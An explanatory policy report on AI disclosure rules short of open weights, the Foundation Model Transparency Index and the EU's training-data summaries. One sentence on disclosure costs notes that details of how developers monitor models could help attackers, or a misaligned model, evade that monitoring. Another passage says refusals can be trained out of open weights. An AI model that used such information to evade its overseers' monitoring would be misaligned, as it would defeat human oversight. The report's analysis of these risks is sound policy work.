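# Disclosure rules for AI models that stop short of open weights: what they could cover and what they cost

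## What can be disclosed about a model, and to whom

A disclosure rule for artificial intelligence requires developers to give others information about their models. The information can range from a web page to the whole model, and the recipients can be the public or a few officials bound to secrecy. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted such rules since 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds a common core. The developer writes a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks, then publishes it, often with parts removed. None of the enacted rules requires a developer to publish the model itself.

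### How developers make and release a model

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code, because it has learned patterns from a very large number of examples. Developers build these models in stages, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts.

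Developers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet. They remove duplicates and some harmful content and convert the rest into a form the model can learn from. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its processing units. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

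Developers then prepare the model for use through post-training, in which they train it further on selected examples and reward good answers. Between rounds they run evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. Producing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

In a closed release, customers reach the model through an app or a programming interface, and the developer keeps the weights. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, and Meta also attached restrictive licence conditions to its Llama models, even though people often call open-weight models open source. A developer can therefore publish a model's weights without disclosing what went into it, or keep the weights and publish a long account of its data and tests.

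### Four choices in a disclosure rule

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, he commissioned a study to guide later legislation. That study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), treats what developers should disclose, and to whom, as central to any transparency rule. Legislators must also decide when the information is due and whether anyone checks it, and a rule can fail if they get either wrong.

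Developers can disclose information from any stage of a model's development. Information about training data matters for copyright if the developer used works without their owners' consent, and for safety if images of child abuse got into the data. Information about methods and computation shows how the developer trained the model and at what scale. Evaluation results give early evidence of how a model may affect people, but readers can judge an outside test only if they know how long the testers had and who paid them. Releasing the weights is the most extensive form of disclosure.

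Recipients differ in how they can use this information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* leans towards disclosure to the public, on the grounds that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources to look for it. A regulator can receive material that would be risky to publish. Business customers need to know a model's limits before they build a product on it. Vetted outsiders can also ask questions. For one risk report, Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR existing internal documents and answered its written and spoken questions. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) say they would like to see more arrangements of this kind.

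Information disclosed before a model's release can still affect the decision to release it. After that, it mainly helps users and investigators. Anthropic's proposal for minimum rules would require developers to publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards, when they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability. Illinois developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to their public ones, and tell everyone else a little later, when rivals have less to gain from knowing.

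Regulators mostly rely on developers' own statements rather than independent checks. In California and New York, a developer need only state whether it used an outside evaluator. CSIS found that legislators in both states dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their drafts. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, does call for outside evaluation, but it exempts developers whose model resembles one already considered safe and those who cannot find suitable experts. Illinois went furthest. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent party for a yearly compliance audit, which California and New York do not. Such an audit can establish that a developer did what it promised,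 but it need not assess whether the promises were adequate.

| Choice | Range of options | Example of a rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Weights, training data, methods and computation, evaluations | California's AB 2013: developers publish information about the training data of generative AI systems | *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* |
| To whom | Public, regulator, business customers, vetted outsiders | EU AI Act: a training data summary for the public, other information for authorities and for firms that build on the model | *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* |
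| When | Before release, at release, at intervals, after an incident | California's SB 53: quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models | Charnock and colleagues |
| Whether anyone checks | No check, optional outside review, compulsory audit | Illinois's SB 315: a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Latham & Watkins |

### Why not require open weights?

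A document covers only what its writer thought of or had to address, but people who have the weights can examine the model themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some research into a model's internal workings requires direct access to its parameters, which a programming interface does not supply. Outsiders with the weights can also compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour and attack the model with the same tools a real adversary would use.

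They can also adapt it, and Bengio and colleagues give the examples of a minority language, legal drafting and medical notes. A hospital could run its adapted copy on its own machines, so that patients' records never leave the building. Having a copy also protects users from losing access to the model, which no system card can do. A start-up that rents access to a closed model depends on a supplier who may cut it off if the start-up becomes a competitor. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, raised this danger in a 2024 study of open weights.

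However, nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights without the data and the code, so even if developers had to publish weights, copyright owners still could not be sure whether their work was used in training.

The main objection to a duty to release weights is that a developer can release a closed model later but cannot withdraw an open one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights still has them. Faults are also harder to fix in an open model, because the developer can only offer an update and hope that people install it, whereas the operator of a closed model can correct a fault for all users at once.

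Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with the weights can train the refusals away and pass the altered copy on. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, sometimes even when the data is ordinary and harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material before training can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than protections added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful knowledge. It is uncertain how well any of these defences would hold against a determined attacker.

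The risk varies widely across models. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of openness may well outweigh the risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest frontier models takes so much hardware and skill that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is somewhat reassuring, but those actors could also do the most damage, and a mandate would presumably be aimed at frontier models.

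The last objection is that a company required to give its competitors the models it trains has less reason to pay for training new ones. NTIA mentioned that reliance on open models might weaken incentives for expensive research, but did not try to measure the effect. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published weights by choice, so open release evidently suits some companies some of the time, but we can infer little from this about how much they would invest if release were mandatory.

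Governments have mostly encouraged openness without compelling it. NTIA advised monitoring the risks of open weights rather than restricting them for the time being. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* promised open models a supportive environment and left the decision to release "fundamentally up to the developer". EU legislators exempted open models from some of the AI Act's transparency duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Industry has not asked governments to require openness either. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and 28 other signatories urged US policymakers in July 2026 to support open weights and avoid premature restrictions, while acknowledging that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

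*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring developers to publish, after a delay, a much smaller analog of each frontier model for outsiders to study. A regulator could also examine the full weights confidentially.

### What disclosure can cost

Rules that stop short of open weights still have costs, and nearly all of them fall under four heads.

Complying with a disclosure rule takes staff time, legal review and computation. Describing an existing policy requires little of these, but producing new test results can require a lot, because evaluations that have a model carry out long software or research tasks are hard to run reliably and need substantial computing. Charnock and colleagues still expect the burden to be manageable for frontier developers, who already publish many such results. NTIA worried more about smaller companies.

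A developer can lose competitive advantage when rivals learn from what it discloses. Trade secret law protects part of this information, provided that it is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. For instance, a developer that revealed how much of its computation goes to internal models might give away its research strategy, and competitors might speed up in response. Legislators should be careful about counting this as a loss to society, because competitors and their customers gain much of what the developer loses. Society as a whole is worse off chiefly if developers invest less or race harder as a result.

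Disclosure also exposes developers to lawsuits. A list of data sources can show a novelist that a developer used her books, and a court can compare a developer's conduct with its published promises. Bad publicity and regulators' attention tend to accompany this exposure. But disclosure can also reduce legal risk, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that developers who can demonstrate good practice could face less liability. And where a developer has broken the law, a successful claim against it is arguably a benefit of the disclosure rule.

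A disclosure creates a security risk when it helps someone do harm. A detailed description of how a developer monitors its models could help an attacker evade the monitoring, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could use the same information. The resulting harm can affect both the developer and people who had no part in the decision to disclose.

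### The main positions

Supporters of disclosure as a first step point to how little legislators know. John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and that mandated transparency at least holds developers to their own safety commitments. Supporters also hope that companies will compete to look careful once outsiders can compare them. Political experience favours this approach too. CSIS found that the heaviest state bills failed and that modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

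Others consider this far too weak, because a developer can describe a danger accurately and release the model anyway. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that companies should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, whether or not they publish the weights. Some in Congress have moved in that direction. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The two camps disagree mostly about whether disclosure changes what companies do. If it does, binding standards can wait until legislators know enough to write good ones.

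Opponents of broad disclosure worry about trade secrets and security, with good reason, because the details that make a document useful to an auditor often make it useful to a rival or an attacker. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, also objects that many proposals assume one company controls a product's distribution and can govern what happens downstream. An open-weight developer often cannot see who uses its model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests turning instead to the sites that host models, which can at least count downloads.

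To protect secrets, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public summaries and sharing the sensitive detail with regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. They think this would deal with most of the risk, except that a regulator might object to what it learns. Journalists and academics, who are often the first to notice harm, would see only the summaries.

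## What developers disclose voluntarily: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers published a good deal about their models before any law required it, and a disclosure rule is worth having only if it adds to that. The longest-running measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities score large AI companies out of 100 for what they make public. ("Foundation model" means roughly the same as "general-purpose AI model".) The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), covered ten companies. The latest edition listed on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), dates from December 2025 and covers 13, with scores based on models such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

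### How a company earns a point

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides them into three groups. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computation and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens once people use it. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer.

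In 2023 the index's researchers searched for the evidence themselves. Since 2024 they have asked companies to submit a report addressing every indicator, and companies can use the report to disclose information for the first time. The researchers contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and seven agreed to submit a report. The researchers wrote reports for six more companies that they thought too important to leave out. For these, they relied on the companies' official documents and used an AI agent to help with the search.

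Two researchers then score every answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company sees its provisional scores and can contest them or disclose more. In 2023 all ten companies replied and eight contested their scores, according to AI as Normal Technology's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* In 2025 this stage raised the average score by almost ten points.

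One of the 2025 indicators covers the cost of building the model. IBM earned the point by estimating that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trial runs to find good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training. Writer, which sells models to businesses, also earned the point, with a looser estimate of $7–8 million. Google declined to answer because the figure was highly confidential, and neither it nor the other ten companies earned the point.

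A rough figure therefore gets the same score as a detailed one, and the scoring procedure includes no check against a company's accounts. Wan and colleagues calculate that IBM spent 40% of its total on data and Writer spent none, but Writer may have left data out of its estimate, so the two figures may not be comparable.

Companies can sometimes earn a point without supplying the information. For example, a developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. Since 2025, it has been able to earn the point by saying it doesn't know and naming the supplier that does.

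### What companies publish and what they withhold

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The 2025 scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, the highest in any edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Weights of main model in 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Open | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Closed | Company |
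| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Open | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Closed | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Closed | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Closed | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Open | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Open | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Open | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Closed | Researchers |
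| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Closed | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Closed | Researchers |

Companies disclose the most about what their customers need to know. On average they earned 69% of the points for acceptable use policies and 69% for release practices, and all 13 publish their terms of use and a log of changes. They earned only 15% for the size and make-up of their training data, 25% for how much people use the model and for what, and 26% for computation. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Ten companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their models.

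Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities than about risks because good capability results help to sell a model, while evidence of risk can invite lawsuits.

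Several companies now explain why they withhold information. Anthropic said that the information for 27 indicators is proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, including that details of its data sources could help attackers plant harmful material in them, and that computation figures could help rivals work out its methods.

IBM earned all 34 upstream points, so full disclosure is evidently possible. But IBM probably gives up less by disclosing than a frontier developer would. Granite cost a small fraction of what a leading model does, so rivals have much less to learn from it. Wan and colleagues found that developers said the least about computation for the models thought to have used the most.

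Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose far more than the rest. Wan and colleagues put a company in this group if it offers a programming interface to its main model but no mobile app. Averaging the published scores gives 68 for the four such companies (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon), 30 for the seven with both an interface and an app, and 22.5 for Meta and Midjourney, which the researchers class as consumer-facing. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards, whereas few people choosing a chatbot would know how to use that information.

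All four business-facing companies also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score. That cannot fully explain their generally higher scores, because Google, OpenAI and Meta did the same and averaged about 36. However, only three of the four fit the pattern, since Amazon scored slightly below Google.

### Did transparency fall in 2025?

The average score dropped by 17 points, much of it for reasons other than companies becoming more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' announcement of the new scores, presents the drop as a decline in transparency.

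Most of the decline came from a change in which companies the index scored. Five companies that had averaged about 63 left and four that averaged 21.5 joined, which accounts for 11 points of the decline. The rest came from the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, whose average fell from about 55 to 49.

Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged. Of the rest, 55 were new and 36 came from revising, splitting or merging old ones. The researchers also deliberately made some indicators harder to satisfy. In 2024 any clear description of several capabilities earned a point, but in 2025 a company had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for during post-training. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

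Two other changes help explain Mistral's fall from 55 to 18. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but left it to the researchers in 2025. Reports by the researchers score about half as much on average as those companies write themselves, partly because they cannot include unpublished facts. Mistral's main model also changed from open weights to closed. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is better evidence of a real drop in disclosure, because Meta wrote its own report both times.

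The best evidence of decline comes from Wan and colleagues' comparison of what companies said on the same subjects in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed this for its 2025 model. In 2024 Meta gave both the type and number of chips it used. In 2025 it gave only the type and the total hours of computing, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. These examples show that some leading companies withdrew information, but not how much the industry as a whole withdrew.

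Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted submitted reports, compared with 30% in 2025. The researchers contacted a somewhat different set of companies each time, but two of the nine repeat participants also stopped writing their own reports.

The rise in 2024 also needs careful interpretation because companies were writing their own reports for the first time, although the indicators had not changed since 2023. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) calculate in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that newly published information added 14.2 points to the average score. This was a real improvement in what the public knew, but some of it was easy to make. For example, scores for the treatment of data workers rose partly because several companies stated that they used no outside workers.

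AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 without a change of model, while OpenAI, also assessed on the same model in both years, gained one point. Both companies could have answered more questions in 2023, but only AI21 Labs chose to answer more when asked. The six companies in all three editions averaged about 36, then 54, then 43, so their average is still higher than in the first edition, even though the test has become stricter.

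Other evidence also suggests that companies disclose more when asked specific questions. Sixteen companies voluntarily committed to the Biden administration that they would, among other things, protect model weights from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues found in *Do AI companies make good on voluntary commitments to the White House?* (2025) that 11 of them had published nothing about that commitment by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of these disclosures.

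### Do open-weight developers say more about data and methods?

In 2025 the five companies with open-weight main models averaged 50 points overall, and the eight with closed ones averaged about 35. The gap was widest for upstream information. IBM and AI21 Labs account for most of the gap, so the last column below excludes them. The percentages are averages of the company scores that Wan and colleagues report.

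| Subject | Five open-weight developers | Eight closed developers | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta only |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired its data | 52% | 18% | 22% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 32% | 5% | 20% |
| Computation | 40% | 17% | 26% |
| The model's basic design | 80% | 13% | 75% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta make some of the most influential open models, but they say little more than closed developers about where their training data came from. Meta and Google earned the same score on that topic. The three open developers all disclose how much data they used, but not which languages or subjects it covered. They score far higher for disclosing their models' design, though anyone who downloads the weights can see much of that.

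Even fewer developers disclose their methods. Of the five open-weight developers, only IBM released code for training its model as well as running it. A separate duty to disclose data and methods would therefore increase disclosure even for open models.

### Does a high score mean useful disclosure?

Nathan Lambert and three colleagues criticized the first edition in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. They argued that the index really measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. A company could rise in the rankings, they said, by hiring people to write something about every item, without changing its conduct or revealing much of value. GPT-4 scored 48 even though OpenAI had said almost nothing about how it built the model. The critics considered access to the weights and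 training data fundamental, but it was worth only three points.

The critics had a stake in the index's results because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open research model in the index, or belonged to institutions that had. But they did find errors. For example, the researchers had marked BLOOM-Z down for not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, even though that information was in the paper linked from its documentation.

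Bommasani and colleagues told the critics that releasing weights earned points on six indicators. This was a weak reply, because GPT-4 had scored on five of those six with its weights closed. They largely agree with their critics about the risk of gaming. They acknowledge that companies can feign transparency to deflect scrutiny, and that the scoring was generous, with half-points usually rounded up. But they argue that public information can still do good if auditors, outside experts and affected communities use it.

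The 2025 revision addressed some of the criticism. A company that wants credit for a repeatable evaluation must now publish its code and prompts, and vague descriptions earn less credit. The researchers still award points based on what companies state, so a false claim made confidently could score as well as a true one.

IBM's score of 95 suggests that the critics were partly right. Almost all of its answers follow the layout of the researchers' sample answers, as one would expect from a company trying to score well. (Stanford's AI institute has a partnership with IBM, which Wan and colleagues say did not affect the scores.) But IBM also published facts that outsiders could hardly have worked out, including the breakdown of its costs.

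Much less is known about who uses these disclosures. Some developers told the researchers in 2024 that they had taken part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Others said they tell customers more than they can share with the public, and these private disclosures do not count toward their index scores.

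## Europe's public summaries of training data

Training data was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least in the 2025 index. Both California and the European Union now require disclosure about it. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and even Midjourney, which tied for last place in the index, have done so for at least some models. But rights holders can learn little from most of these summaries about whose work the developers used.

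### Who gets what under Article 53

Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. They must also tell businesses that build on a model how to use it, and publish the training data summary for the public. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) explains that developers also need a copyright policy that respects opt-outs, which are notices from copyright owners forbidding others to copy their work for automated analysis. EU copyright law otherwise allows much of this copying.

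The Code of Practice's transparency chapter offers developers a standard form for documenting a model for regulators and business customers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* xAI signed the safety chapter but not the transparency one. It has still published training-data summaries for two Grok models, because Article 53 requires them whether or not a developer signs the Code.

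The Act excuses open-source models from the documentation for regulators and businesses, but not from the copyright policy or the public summary. Keeping the summary compulsory makes sense because a model's weights do not reveal its training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, and the Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

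### What the template requires

Developers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025. The template covers data from every stage of training, whether or not the data is under copyright. It does not cover documents that a finished model only looks up while answering a question.

| Subject | What the developer must publish | What it can keep private |
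|---|---|---|
| Types and amounts of data | Which of text, images, audio and video it used, a size range for each, the languages and the latest collection date | Exact amounts and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for which types of data | Who the rights holders are and what they supplied |
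| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
| Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, collection dates, kinds of site and the top 10% of domains | The other domains, and individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it used people's conversations with its models or data from its other products, and which products | How much it used |
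| Synthetic data (the output of other AI models) | Names of the released models that produced it, and information about any unreleased ones | How it produced the data |
| Other sources | A description of, for example, books it scanned or examples it paid people to write | Names of suppliers |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of its internal methods |

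The size ranges are broad. For text, a developer ticks a box for less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A model trained on 11 trillion tokens falls in the same range as one trained on 100 trillion.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that the developer used. This keeps the list short, because a developer can have at most 33 large datasets of any one type, such as text.

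The rule on scraped websites is the most demanding. It covers pages collected by crawlers, which are programs that download web pages automatically. The developer ranks the domains (basic site addresses, such as example.com) by how much content it took from each and names the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, which limits their compliance costs. A large developer that crawled ten million domains would have to name one million.

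This rule has a large gap because it covers only pages that the developer collected or paid someone to collect. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The template treats it as a public dataset, so developers can name the archive without naming any site in it. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about how far the 10% rule extends.

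The Commission tried to stop developers from avoiding disclosure by training a private model on sensitive data and using its output to train a second model. A developer that does this must describe the first model's data too, if it knows what the data was and rights holders need the information.

Trade secrets explain most of the third column. The Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", and the Commission says it weighed each field against developers' need for secrecy. The Commission requires little about licensed data on the grounds that the rights holders are already parties to the licence. This is reasonable for those rights holders, but a publisher negotiating its first licence cannot learn from the summary which other rights holders have one.

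Developers must publish the summary by the time they put the model on the EU market, on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. If they train the model further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially. For models released before 2 August 2025, they have until 2 August 2027 and can leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

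### Does the template name too little?

*How to train your GPAI model*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, says rights holders had pressed for more openness as developers became more secretive. The template does not require developers to say whether they used a particular author's books, which is what she most wants to know. If she publishes on her own small website, its domain will probably fall outside the top 10%. If her work appears on a huge site, the developer may name the site, but she still cannot tell whether her pages were copied.

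The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. The AI Office will not check whether a developer used a particular work. The Commission refers rights holders to mediation and the courts for that, so the summary can at best help them decide whether to pursue a claim.

Open Future, a think tank that had drafted its own blueprint for the template, makes a related criticism in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. It welcomes the template's scope, including its coverage of every stage of training, but says the Commission reduced the detail by accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures for the size and composition of datasets.

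The Commission replies, in effect, that the Act provides only for a summary and that a list of works would go beyond that. I think the critics are right about the size ranges, but a full list of the top 10% of domains would still be a major disclosure. The bigger problem so far is that developers do not supply it.

### How researchers grade the summaries

The most thorough check on the summaries is *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz of Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla. They break the template into 242 questions and score each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. They give separate grades for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it).

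AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives questions weights from 1, for the date of the last update, to 25, for the list of scraped domains. The researchers convert the weighted scores into percentages and then into grades, from A+ for 95% or more to F for less than 25%.

These grades do not show whether a developer broke the law. The researchers count optional fields to reward developers who volunteer extra information, so a summary could lose marks while meeting every legal requirement. They also chose the weights by judgement. For the first five documents, one researcher scored the answers and another reviewed the scores, which is a weaker safeguard than the independent double scoring in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The researchers assume that an answer is true unless something in the summary contradicts it, so a developer could earn a good grade with false information.

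In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the template. By early December they had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's live results page. The table gives a selection.

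| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus v1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
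| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Only seven summaries received an A or A+ for usefulness, and they came from four small developers: Pleias, OpenLLM France, the Swiss AI Initiative and Bria AI. Twenty-seven received a D+ or lower, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek.

Small developers of open models have less to keep secret. The French company Pleias makes Baguettotron, which has only 321 million parameters, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Pleias trained another model, Pleias 1.0, on an entirely public and documented collection of texts, according to the French computing agency GENCI, so rivals would gain little from reading about data they can already download.

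The researchers skip questions that do not apply, so a developer that uses only ready-made public datasets cannot lose marks for failing to list scraped domains. The template also requires very little about licensed data, and Bria AI, which trained its Bria 3.2 image model only on such data, earned a B+ and an A+. The gap in grades therefore partly reflects how developers get their data, not only how candid they are.

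DeepSeek's grades show that, as in the voluntary index, publishing the weights is no guarantee of openness about data.

The researchers also found no summary for 46 models that they think need one. Fourteen are Google's and six are Anthropic's. Four are IBM's Granite models and two are Writer's, even though these two companies had the highest scores in the 2025 index. IBM may well have published the same facts elsewhere, but rights holders looking for the standard form will not find it.

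The figure of 46 is preliminary. It may be too high because one summary can cover several models if its contents apply equally to all of them. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not need its own if Luna is its base. The figure may also be too low because the list has no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, and neither company appears among the published summaries.

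### A good summary and a poor one

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Apertus 1.5 models, which come from a Swiss public research effort. It states that the models were trained on 17 trillion tokens of text, although the institute could have just ticked the box for more than 10 trillion. It names 18 large public datasets, mostly with links and licences, and points readers to a complete list online. A legal publisher, for instance, can see that the institute used Multi Legal Pile, a collection of statutes, court decisions and contracts, and can inspect its contents.

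The institute also explains that it handled opt-outs by checking which websites had barred common AI crawlers by January 2025 and removing their pages from older collections going back to 2013. This gave website owners who objected only recently some protection against earlier copying.

Even this summary has gaps. The institute said it used crawlers and created synthetic data, but left out the details that should accompany those answers. These gaps may be why Apertus 1.5 has a B+ for transparency, while the original Apertus has an A.

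OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI selected the highest range for every type of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video. It named only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and did not say which of the archive's many editions it used, so outsiders cannot check which pages the archive contained.

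The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gave only categories, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. When asked whether it had licensing agreements with rights holders, it added a box marked "Other" instead of ticking yes or no, and described its partnerships in general terms. It answered no to training on users' interactions with the model, but yes to using data from its other products, including ChatGPT. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer could easily conclude that OpenAI had not used ChatGPT data.

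The summary does contain some useful facts. OpenAI named its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners know which one to block, and said it had collected pages from about 2018 to December 2025. It also disclosed that GPT-5.4 generated some of the training data. But a newspaper can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI scraped its archive before the newspaper blocked GPTBot.

Omissions like OpenAI's are common. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) assessed the 39 summaries the researchers had found by then and reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Mistral had not even named its crawlers. Google had used one document for a family of models, which makes it hard to tell what data went into each. Several companies had put their summaries on pages so obscure that the researchers found them almost by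 accident.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to publish took effect a year before the AI Office could enforce it, and large developers mostly waited. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes Google for releasing Gemini 3 Pro in 2025 with a vague paragraph about its data instead of the completed template. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on the EU market on 23 April 2026, but the first version of its summary is dated 29 July, more than three months late and four days before enforcement began. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. The summaries do not name OpenAI's sources, but their timing suggests that the prospect of fines persuaded the company to publish them.

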